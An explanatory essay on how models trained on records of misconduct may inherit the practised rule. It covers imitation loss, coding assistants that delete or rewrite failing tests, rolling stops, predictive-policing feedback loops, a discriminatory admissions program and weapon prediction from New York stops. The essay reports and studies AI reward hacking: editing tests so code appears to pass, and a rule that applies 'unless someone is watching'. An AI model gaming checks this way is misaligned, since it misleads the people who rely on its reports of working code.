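# What models learn from training data produced by rule-breaking

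## What could a model inherit from a record of misconduct?

Machine-learning models learn much of their behaviour from examples of how others behaved. A self-driving system learns from recordings of human drivers, a crime-forecasting tool from a police department's files, and a language model from text that people or other models wrote. Some of this material comes from misconduct, meaning that the people or programs behind it were breaking a law, a professional standard or the instructions for their task. It often contains no sign that what they did was wrong. Which norms does a model adopt when it trains on such data? Here, a record is data that someone's conduct leaves behind and that developers use for training. The demonstrator is the person, institution or model whose conduct the record shows.

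One such record comes from the US Justice Department's *Investigation of the Baltimore City Police Department* (2016). An officer watched a 22-year-old Black man walk through an area with a reputation for crime and turn into an alley. He stopped the man, questioned him and took him to the district headquarters to identify him. US law allows such a stop only if the officer can point to "specific and articulable facts" that suggest a crime. This officer had none, and the Justice Department concluded that the stop lacked legal grounds from the outset. He still wrote it up in an incident report, and a supervisor signed it.

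A second case comes from software, where programmers check their work with tests, short programs that run the software and compare its output with the right answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts the complaint of a developer whose tests were failing that an AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. An assistant can also rewrite the test. If the program returns 3 where it should return 2, the assistant can change the test to expect 3, and the transcript of the session ends in apparent success. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists subtler shortcuts, such as changing the time limits or which tests run.

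The third demonstrator is a driver who rolls through stop signs. In the *Driver Behavior Study*, by the cycling advocacy group Bicycle Colorado and a traffic-camera company, nearly half of the drivers treated stop signs as yield signs. Footage of such drivers can become training data. According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that version 12 of Tesla's driving software has no line of code instructing the car to stop at a stop sign, and that the system trains on video from Teslas on the road.

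In each case the official rule, which was supposed to govern the conduct, differs from the practised rule, the pattern the demonstrators actually followed. The practised rule is seldom plain lawlessness. Observers in Quebec between 1979 and 1985 found that 59% to 78% of drivers stopped completely when there was cross-traffic, but only 12% to 33% did when there was none. The drivers' rule was something like "stop if anyone is coming, otherwise slow down and look". The coding assistant's practised rule is to make the tests pass. For police in parts of Baltimore, it was to "clear corners", which many officers understood to mean questioning and dispersing people who stood on the pavement.

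### How training turns a record into behaviour

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes two forms of training feedback. An expert can show the learner how to do the task, or can score the learner's own attempts.

Imitation learning uses demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect pairs of a situation and the action that the demonstrator took in it. For each situation the model puts out a probability for every available action, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the demonstrated actions become more probable. The quantity to minimise, as *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) gives it, is the average over the record of

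−log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model assigns to action a in situation s. This loss is small when the model expected what the demonstrator did, and large when the action came as a surprise.

Demonstrators took action a in situation s with frequency p(a | s). The model's average loss in that situation is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to π. The entropy measures how varied the demonstrators' actions were, and the model cannot change it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrators' frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so minimising prediction error pushes the model towards the frequencies in the record. *Learning Representative Trajectories of Dynamical Systems via Domain-Adaptive Imitation* (2023) describes cloning in these terms.

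Suppose 70 of 100 recorded drivers rolled through an empty intersection and 30 stopped. A model that gives rolling a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives it 0.1 would obey the law more often, but its loss is 1.64, and further training will push the probability towards 0.7. The loss formula includes the situation and the action, but has no term for whether the action was permitted. Papers on imitation learning usually call the demonstrator an "expert", which presupposes conduct worth copying, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) states that the learner is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

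The result holds only for situations that the record covers, and only as far as the record describes them. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that in all forms of cloning, a small error can carry the system into situations that no demonstrator met, so a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use. Many different models can fit the same record equally well and behave differently outside it. The record may also omit important details of the situations it does cover. The Justice Department found that most of Baltimore's stop reports did not describe the facts behind the stop, which determine whether it was lawful. A model trained on such reports would not learn from them how to tell lawful stops from unlawful ones, however long it trained.

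Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a language model, which generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Unlike a cloned driver, the model has already learned something about laws, software tests and what people call cheating, because it trained on a vast body of text before SFT.

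In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. For coding tasks, the reward usually comes from running the tests. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that training therefore reinforces a trick that satisfies the tests just as it would reinforce a real solution. Scoring well without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. A model in RL can discover this misconduct by itself, without the misbehaving demonstrator that an imitator needs.

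Cheats that a model discovers can spread, because developers also use model outputs as training data. In distillation, they train a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In self-training, a model trains on its own outputs, usually after a check has removed the failures. If that check uses the same tests the model learned to fool, the cheating transcripts pass and remain in the training data.

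### What the model might take over

A model that has trained on a record of misconduct could come away with any of five things, or with several at once.

- The official rule: the model acts as the law, the instruction or the standard required, perhaps because enough demonstrators obeyed it, or because earlier training supplied it and the record did not displace it.
- The practised rule: the model acts on the demonstrators' regularity, and so rolls through empty intersections or gets the tests to pass by the shortest route.
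- A disposition to break rules: the model shows a tendency to misbehave in situations unlike those in the record, as when a model that trained on rigged tests also deceives a customer about a refund.
- The skill without the inclination: the model learns to drive or to program, and perhaps also how one fools a test, but does not fool tests unless someone asks.
- The cover story: the model takes over the account that demonstrators gave of their conduct, such as the suspicion that an officer wrote down after the event.

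In most situations the official rule and the practised one call for the same action, so behaviour doesn't show which one a model follows. A car that stops for a crossing lorry may be following either. The two can be told apart only where they conflict, and Zhong and colleagues built coding tasks on that principle. They altered the tests to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing one expected output from 2 to 3, and instructed the models to put the specification first. A program can then pass only by violating the official rule. An empty intersection creates the same conflict for drivers. For police stops, one would compare a person on a street corner about whom the officer knows nothing with a person whom specific facts connect to a crime but who is in a neighbourhood where officers rarely stop anyone. Questioning the model about the rule is not enough, since a system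 may be able to recite the traffic code and still roll through the intersection.

To detect a disposition, researchers need to train one model on cheating transcripts and another on honest transcripts of the same tasks, then test both in situations that have nothing to do with programming. Without the honest model for comparison, a rise in bad conduct might be a side effect of fine-tuning itself. The situations need to be unrelated to programming because a model that rewrites tests in a second programming language has only applied the rule it practised to a similar task. There is no sharp cutoff for how different a situation must be before misbehaviour in it counts as a disposition.

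To distinguish skill from inclination, one can measure both how often the model commits the violation under ordinary instructions and how often it succeeds when someone explicitly requests it. If it often succeeds on request but rarely commits the violation otherwise, that suggests skill alone. Both rates need to be compared with the model's rates before training, because it may already have had the skill. The drivers comply more when police are present, so a practised rule can include the clause "unless someone is watching". A model that inherited such a rule would look harmless in any test that it could recognise as a test. Tests therefore also need to vary the signs of observation.

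Checking the cover story requires evidence from outside the record, such as camera footage of the stop or a log of the files that the assistant changed. An account may have little to do with the event, as happened in Baltimore. During a ride-along with Justice Department officials, a patrol officer objected that he had no valid reason to stop a group of young men, and his sergeant replied, "Then make something up." A shift commander gave officers a template for trespassing arrests that already described the arrestee as "A BLACK MALE", according to Anchorage Daily News' *Justice Department releases blistering report of racial bias by Baltimore police* (2016). A model could believe such accounts and conclude that the stops had grounds. It could also learn to produce such accounts itself. To test for this, one can remove the facts that would support a stated reason and see whether the model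 still gives that reason.

A model may repeat misconduct found in its training record without having learned it from that record. Tesla's cars once rolled through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour because of a function that the company introduced in a 2020 software version and disabled in a later recall, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. A model trained to imitate human drivers might do the same because the drivers in its data did. Attributing the conduct to the record requires comparing models that differ only in the record they were trained on.

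### Three kinds of fault in a record

How much a model can recover from a bad record depends on how the record went bad. Random error, such as an officer ticking the wrong box or a driver misjudging where the line is, is the mildest fault, and more data helps to overcome it. These mistakes are unrelated, so they tend to cancel out when a model estimates an average. They also stay in the minority, so a model that always picks the most probable action leaves them out.

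When most demonstrators share a violation, by contrast, more data only makes the model's estimate of the practised rule more exact. Picking the most probable action makes things worse, raising the violation rate from 70% to 100% in the example of the empty intersection. The violation also doesn't stand out as an anomaly, because the law-abiding drivers are the unusual ones. To follow the official rule, a model has to get it from another source, such as the text of the law or the program's specification.

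In the worst case, the misconduct has distorted the record itself because people falsified entries or left events out. New York's police files have both problems. In *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report*, the department's court-appointed monitor, Denerstein (2026), judged 9% of the audited stop reports from the last quarter of 2025 to describe unlawful stops, while the reviewing supervisors had objected to only 2%. Supervisors therefore approved at least roughly seven in nine of the reports of unlawful stops. A developer who used that approval as the label for "lawful" would teach the model to be as lenient as the supervisors. Other stops left no report. The monitor estimates that officers failed to report more than 5,500 stops properly in 2025, or 18% of the total.

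An action's share of the record is proportional to p(a | s), how often demonstrators took it, multiplied by the chance that it was recorded. Officers who do not report their bad stops make misconduct look rarer than it was. A faulty check in self-training makes it look more common. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a coding task, of which 40 are honest solutions that pass, 10 are cheats that pass and 50 are honest failures. The check keeps the 50 that passed, and the share of cheats rises from 10% to 20%. More data of the same kind corrects neither distortion, because each new entry has gone through the same filter. Correcting them requires a second source that the demonstrators did not control. Body-camera footage, which the New York monitor relies on to find unreported stops, only partly meets this requirement, because it exists only where an officer switched the camera on.

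## What does a model learn from records of unlawful policing?

Since about 2008, police departments have used their own records to forecast crime, a practice called predictive policing. Place-based systems forecast where crimes will happen in the coming hours or days, and departments send patrols there. Person-based systems rank people by their risk of committing or suffering violence.

A forecasting model produces a map or a ranking that officers act on. It can learn the part of the practised rule that governs where officers go and whom they watch. Because it does not stop anyone itself, it cannot copy an unlawful stop the way a cloned driver can copy a rolling stop. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, used only the type, place and time of each past incident. None of these indicates whether an officer had legal grounds to act. Unlike a model that predicts the outcome of a stop,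 a model with these inputs cannot learn the official rule or learn to break it.

### How misconduct enters the files

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) collects cases in which corrupt, biased or unlawful practices shaped police data. In New Orleans, the distortion began with whom officers chose to arrest. The Justice Department found that officers targeted transgender residents, sometimes fabricated evidence against them, and used an archaic "crimes against nature" statute that put offenders on the sex-offender register. People convicted under this statute made up about 40% of the register, and 80% of them were Black. The police had to monitor everyone on the register, so a biased arrest also led to further police contact.

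Officers also decide what to write down. In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers said in a survey that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some of these commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. Other officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. The department's files could therefore contain too few serious crimes and too many minor ones. In Los Angeles, the police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012.

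A place-based model counts planted drugs as a drug crime at that address and has no record of an assault that the victim didn't report. Boilerplate justifications, such as Baltimore's template for trespassing arrests, affect the model only indirectly, by helping baseless arrests pass as valid incidents that it then counts. In Chicago, the Justice Department found that video contradicted some officers' reports, and that some of those reports had led to false arrests and convictions. A system that uses the text of such reports could also learn their wording, but PredPol's did not use it.

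### Which forecasting systems used tainted files?

Richardson and colleagues looked for US jurisdictions where a predictive system was developed or used at the same time as official action against illegal policing. That action could be a government investigation, a court ruling or a consent decree, which is a reform agreement that a court enforces. They found 13. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or run the system. In the other four, they could not tell from public documents whether it was available. These figures are weak evidence about police departments in general, because the study only included jurisdictions that had faced official action over illegal policing. The systems also may not have used all the data available to them.

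Chicago offers the clearest link between unlawful policing and a predictive model. The Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that many of the stops Chicago police made in 2012 and 2013 were unlawful and that they fell disproportionately on Black residents. The Justice Department, which reviewed files from 2011 to 2016, found a pattern of unconstitutional force. During those years, Chicago police were using the Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The scores drew on earlier arrests for drugs, weapons and violence, among other things, whether or not the arrests led to a conviction. The version released in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and 56% of the city's Black men under 30 had a score.

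But unlawful arrests do not explain all of the scores. More than a third of the people on the list had no history of arrest or victimisation, and almost 70% of that group still had a high score. The list also generated new records. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that people on an early version were 50% more likely than comparable people to have a contact card, the form that officers fill in after a street stop. The researchers found no reduction in gun violence.

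In New Orleans the link is very probable. The Justice Department documented unlawful stops, searches and arrests there between 2005 and 2011. In 2012 the city began using software from the data-mining company Palantir, under a contract unknown to the public and key officials. City presentations show that its inputs included police reports and field information cards, which document officers' encounters with residents. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned these data. They note that the system mostly flagged young Black men, the group that the police had targeted, but concede that this match could have other explanations.

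The evidence from Maricopa County, Arizona, shows only a risk that a model learned from records of unlawful policing. A federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. The office had no known predictive system of its own, but four cities in the county used or tested one. Two of these cities, Mesa and Glendale, also belonged to a data-sharing platform that held the sheriff's records from the unlawful period. It is unknown whether any of those records reached a forecasting model.

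Even for Chicago, the study shows that tainted data went into a system, but not how much the data changed the system's scores. Measuring that would require comparing those scores with scores produced from a record without the unlawful arrests.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Measuring how distorted a crime forecast is requires an estimate of crime that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) made such an estimate for drug use in Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square took illegal drugs. Estimated use was fairly uniform across the city, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside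 them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data. It comes from earthquake research and treats each crime as a shock that makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while. In its simpler form, the forecast rate of incidents in grid square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over earlier incidents there, at times tᵢ. Each incident initially raises the forecast by θω, and the effect fades at rate ω. The algorithm estimates μₙ, θ and ω from recorded incidents, so a square where the police record nothing gets a low forecast however much crime it has.

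For every day of 2011, the researchers noted which squares the algorithm would have flagged. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times that rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. This disparity appeared even without adding crimes discovered by the targeted patrols to the data. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed officers would discover 20% more crime in flagged squares and added these discoveries to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for flagged and unflagged squares then kept growing.

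Critics of the study objected that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests, that it does not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs at home. The researchers replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that their data included reports that had led to no arrest. About 65% of the incidents concerned possession, for which a person's home is a reasonable proxy for where the offense takes place. They had chosen drug crime because health surveys estimate it independently, and they argued that the feedback result holds even if that estimate is wrong.

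The reply about feedback is sound if we assume that more patrols find more crime. But the patrols were hypothetical, because Oakland's police turned the technology down, according to the headline of Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. The study also cannot distinguish unlawful policing from lawful but uneven policing. If officers had made only lawful arrests, but nearly all of them in West Oakland, the record and the forecast would have been similar.

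### Why the taint does not wash out

Even a large amount of new data may not correct a bad start. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a simple model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The officer adds no balls for the other area that day.

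Suppose that both areas have the same crime rate, but that past misconduct has left 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer goes to A with probability 0.6, so the next new record comes from A with probability 0.6 as well. Once it is in the urn, the expected share of red balls is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6.

This is the share at the start, and the same calculation applies to every later record, so the split stays at 60:40 on average.

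A single run can drift, because a few early discoveries in one area attract more patrols to it. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem that the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the standard deviation is about 0.05, and area B ends up ahead in only about 2% of runs. With 6 and 4, the mean is the same, but B ends up ahead in about a quarter of runs. Later discoveries are thus less likely to reverse the ranking in a large tainted record than in a small one. After 100,000 incidents at 60:40, the department would have what looks like overwhelming evidence that A has 50% more crime than B.

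If the crime rates differ, the split shifts toward the area with more crime, but it shifts too far. Patrols are sent to an area more often when it has more balls, and each patrol finds crime at the local rate, so the balls of the area with more crime multiply faster. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share tends to 100%, whatever the starting counts. Patrolling in proportion to crime would mean sending B about 52% of patrols.

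That limit can be very far off, though. In the urn's average behaviour, A's count grows as the 10/11th power of B's. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, they would draw level at about 3,500 each, and B would reach 90% of patrols only after about a hundred trillion records. The urn converges faster when the gap in crime is wider or old records are dropped sooner. PredPol trains on a limited window of past data, which Ensign and colleagues imitated by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. They applied this to two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. The first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in simulations of 1,000 days the urn converged on sending it all of them.

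Their correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police patrol the area. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department drops 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those in B. In the 60:40 example, the chance that a patrol goes to an area and the department keeps what it finds is 0.6 × 0.4 for A and 0.4 × 0.6 for B. Because these are equal, new records arrive in proportion to true crime and gradually dilute the old ones. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way in simulated years of patrols in Oakland, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio, which they had not done before. Instead of discarding incidents, the department can also keep them all and weight each one in inverse proportion to the patrol rate.

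This correction accounts for where officers looked but not for what they did there, because it assumes that a patrol discovers crime at the true local rate. If officers in area A write up two incidents for every real one, by planting evidence or arresting people without grounds, the corrected urn settles at 2:1 even though both areas have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail when discovered crime does not track true crime, as in a department that breaks the law.

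### A trial with real patrols

These are simulations, and the loop depends on patrols producing many new records. Between November 2011 and January 2013, the Los Angeles police ran a randomised trial in three divisions, testing forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars on actual patrols. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either an algorithm or the division's own crime analysts, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days.

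The shares of arrested people who were Black, Latino and white did not differ significantly, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but recorded crime there rose by at least as much, because the algorithm had picked places with more crime.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analysts' maps | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's maps | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' maps | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's maps |
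|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(The North Hollywood arrests are adjusted for unequal numbers of days.)

This is good evidence that replacing analysts with this algorithm did not make arrests in Los Angeles markedly more skewed. It does not show that the arrests were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because the analysts may have passed on the same bias from the same files. The number of arrests inside the boxes was also small. In Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158 while arrests of white people stayed at 6, but this pattern was not statistically significant. The trial did not count stops that ended without an arrest, and much of the unlawful conduct in Baltimore and Chicago took place during such stops. It also could not detect a slow feedback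 loop, because the two kinds of day alternated and crimes recorded on one could inform the maps for the other.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, note that the Los Angeles researchers had ties to PredPol and cite a trial in Pittsburgh where 20,000 patrols of forecast hot spots led to only four arrests. Patrols like those would add almost nothing to the arrest data, so they would hardly affect later forecasts based on it.

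### Do victims' reports solve the problem?

The Los Angeles algorithm used data on crimes that victims mostly report themselves. Vendors have cited their use of such data in response to the criticism that their systems create feedback loops. PredPol said it used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, and the makers of the rival system HunchLab said they also relied on victims' reports.

The urn model gives them some support. Residents' reports come in from both areas every day, wherever the officer is. If the reports match true crime and the two areas have equal crime rates, giving the reports any fixed weight in the data pulls a 60:40 urn back towards 50:50. For the two Oakland districts, whose crime rates differ, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the first district about 60% of patrols when reports and discoveries have equal weight. The correct figure is 56.7%, so the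 error is much smaller than with discoveries alone.

But victims do not report crime at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar and colleagues simulated the consequences for Bogotá, Colombia, where a survey of about 10,000 residents in 19 districts found that the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% by district. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, removed unreported crimes according to each district's reporting rate, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells where it predicted the most crime. The researchers compared these with the true hot spots, which they knew because they had generated the crimes.

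In the simulation, a model trained on every crime placed the right number of hot spots in each district. A model trained only on reported crimes placed, on average, 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% report. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before this second model flagged it. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the distortion came from the data and not from one algorithm. The distortion appeared even though the model had the advantage of a mathematical form that matched the process used to generate the crimes.

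Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate only partly corrected the bias. It brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number but often picked the wrong squares, because it raised the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, and no survey is that detailed.

In Bogotá, the model missed most of the hot spots in Usaquén, one of the city's richest districts, so its errors did not follow wealth in any simple way. Low reporting there probably has little to do with police misconduct, but misconduct does suppress reports elsewhere. In Maricopa County, the Justice Department wrote of a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. A Milwaukee study cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, were far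 less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

Misconduct therefore biases victims' reports in the opposite direction from arrest data. Arrest data make a neighbourhood that the police target unlawfully look more criminal than it is, while victims' reports may make it look safer than it is because people there have stopped calling the police. A department that combines the two sources has no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. The police also influence the data from victims' reports. Richardson and colleagues point out that the officer who answers a call decides whether to record a crime and which one.

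### Use and rules in 2025 and 2026

Motherboard reported a 2014 survey of US police departments in which 38% said they already used predictive policing and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years. Some later gave it up, including New Orleans, which ended its Palantir contract in 2018 after a public outcry. Some departments now also use AI to analyse evidence and draft reports, and one product drafts them directly from body-camera footage (Watford, 2026, *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*). If developers train models on those reports, a model will have drafted some of the police records in the training data.

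Forecasts about individuals also continue. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass names to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. These searches can only find something on the people the analysis picked out. If the finds feed back into the analysis, it will lack results for everyone else, just as the officer in the urn model never sees what happens in the other area.

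Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. This condition resembles the "specific and articulable facts" that US law requires for a police stop. The ban's wording covers only predictions about people, so it does not include forecasts of burglaries by street.

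In the United States, courts and the Justice Department have mainly used consent decrees and similar agreements against unlawful policing. Richardson and colleagues found that none of the agreements they reviewed restricted the use of data from the unlawful period. A department could therefore reform its stops under court supervision and keep training models on records of the old ones.

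## Does the choice of what to predict decide which norm is learned?

A department that keeps its old stop records can still choose what a model should predict from them. The quantity a model predicts is called its target, and the recorded value in each entry is the label. A model trained to predict whom officers stop imitates the officers and learns the rule they follow in practice. If the target is instead whether a stop turned up a weapon, the label depends on how the stop ended, whatever the officer thought beforehand. A model with this target comes closer to the official standard of suspicion, because its predictions can show when a stop had little to support it.

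### A program that copied the selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London built an early system of the first kind. Its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, was also an admissions assessor and wanted to save his colleagues work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written application alone, and about 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so the first screening decided most cases. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote a program with rules that reproduced their choices. He hoped it would also be more consistent than they were.

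He wrote these rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense. But the target was the panel's own decision, and he kept modifying the program until its gradings matched the panel's. In 1979 the school had both the program and the panel assess applications, and the two agreed 90–95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all of the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores made rejection more likely, and the program added 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass an office where an administrator was running the program, and asked him to enter one application in two versions. Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that the applicant scored 19 as a white man,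 which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The commission did not use its power under the Race Relations Act to serve a formal notice on the school, which later offered places to three people it had turned down.

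The program's close match with the panel, which the editorial cites, is weaker evidence than it looks that the program merely reflected existing bias. Sixty applicants are 3% of 2,000, whereas agreement of 90–95% leaves 100 to 200 applicants on whom the program and the panel differed. A program with no penalty, or one harsher than the panel, might therefore have agreed with the panel about as often. Franglen gave better evidence when he told an internal review that the rules came from data on earlier admissions.

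Before the program existed, an outsider would have struggled to prove what the panel was doing. An assessor can always give another reason for a rejection, and can't reread the same application under a different name as if for the first time. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so on the face of it St George's had no problem, as Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* notes. The program turned the practice into a fixed penalty that anyone with access could measure by changing one field and running it again. IEEE Spectrum writes that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into code.

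Someone still had to examine the program. A senior committee reviewed it and saw nothing wrong. William Evans, the administrator whom Collier later found at the screen, raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

### From the stop to its result

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) used the other kind of target in *Precinct or Prejudice*. They selected the 760,502 recorded New York street stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, and labeled each by whether the officer found one. They preferred this label to whether the officer made an arrest, because an arrest involves more discretion and can have nothing to do with the original suspicion.

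Their model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score s, and turns the score into a probability:

P(weapon) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The inputs covered what the officer could have known just before the stop, such as the place and time, the person's age, build and race, and the reasons for suspicion that the officer ticked on the form. The researchers added the share of nearby stops that had found a weapon in the previous year. With all pairwise combinations of inputs, the model had 7,705 variables. They trained it on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010 and applied it to 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. Given one random stop that found a weapon and one that did not, the model gave the first a higher probability 83% of the time. Its probabilities also matched the actual rates of finding weapons.

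Only 3% of the later stops found a weapon, typically a knife. In 43% of them, the model's estimate of the chance of finding one was below 1%. The share was 49% for stops of Black people, 34% for Hispanic people and 19% for white people. Much of the gap came from where police made stops, since they stopped people on weaker evidence in heavily policed areas, particularly in public housing. To separate out race, the researchers had the model estimate, for each stop of a Black person, the chance that a white person stopped in the same circumstances would have a weapon. The average estimate was 3.8%, compared with 2.5% for the Black people, which suggests that officers needed less evidence to stop someone Black. Police would have found half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest predicted chances.

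In *Floyd v. City of New York*, a court case over the same policy, an analysis classified stops by the reasons officers ticked on the form. "Furtive movements" alone did not justify a stop, but "furtive movements" in a "high crime area" did. By this test only 5% of stops lacked grounds, which the judge considered too low. That figure covers stops of every kind, while the 43% covers only weapons stops, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a label based on stated reasons assumes that officers reported their real ones, and Goel and colleagues cite evidence that officers followed "scripts of suspicion" when they filled in the form.

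Predicting whether a stop finds a weapon exposes such scripts, because a reason that officers tick regardless of the facts will not predict weapons. When the researchers fitted a simpler model to 18 of the stated reasons and the location, and did not let any reason lower the estimate, 13 of the reasons, including furtive movements, received a weight of zero. After rounding, three remained: a suspicious object (3 points), a suspicious bulge (1) and the sights and sounds of criminal activity (1). A rule that added up these points and compared the total with a threshold for the area would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops.

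The official rule, reasonable suspicion, still differs from a high chance of finding a weapon. Courts have not translated reasonable suspicion into a probability, and US law generally forbids random searches even if they deter crime. The full model also used race as an input. That helped the researchers measure disparities, but a department that used such a model to choose its stops would be treating race as grounds for suspicion. Officers also fill in the form after the stop. An officer who has just found a knife may be more likely to tick "suspicious object", which would make that reason look more predictive than it was at the time.

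### People who never enter the record

The admissions file at St George's contained a decision on every applicant, but the New York file contains results only for the people officers stopped. If Goel and colleagues' model were applied to everyone on the street, it would make predictions about people unlike those it trained on. They therefore proposed it only as a second check. The officer first decides to stop someone in the usual way, then goes ahead only if the estimated chance of a weapon is high enough.

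Suppose police see 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, who behave identically. They stop everyone with a visible bulge in their clothing. They also stop 300 randomly chosen people from group B who have no bulge.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a bulge (armed) | 100 (20) | 100 (20) |
| People without a bulge (armed) | 900 (9) | 900 (9) |
| Stops | 100 | 400 |
| Weapons found | 20 | 23 |
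| Weapons per 100 stops | 20 | 5.75 |

In both groups, 2.9% of people are armed. If the record omits whether a person had a bulge, a model would predict that members of A are more than three times as likely as members of B to carry a weapon. If the record includes it, the model predicts correctly for people with a bulge and for members of B without one. It has no data on members of A without a bulge, because officers never stopped any.

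A developer might try to make such a model fair by requiring it to flag the same share of innocent people in each group. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that this correction can fail when the developer applies it to the record instead of the whole population. In the example, the record has 80 innocent people from A and 377 from B. Suppose the developer allows the model to flag 20% of the innocent people in each group, which is 16 from A and about 75 from B. The model finds the most weapons by flagging only people with a bulge, so it flags 20% of the people with a bulge in A and 94% in B.

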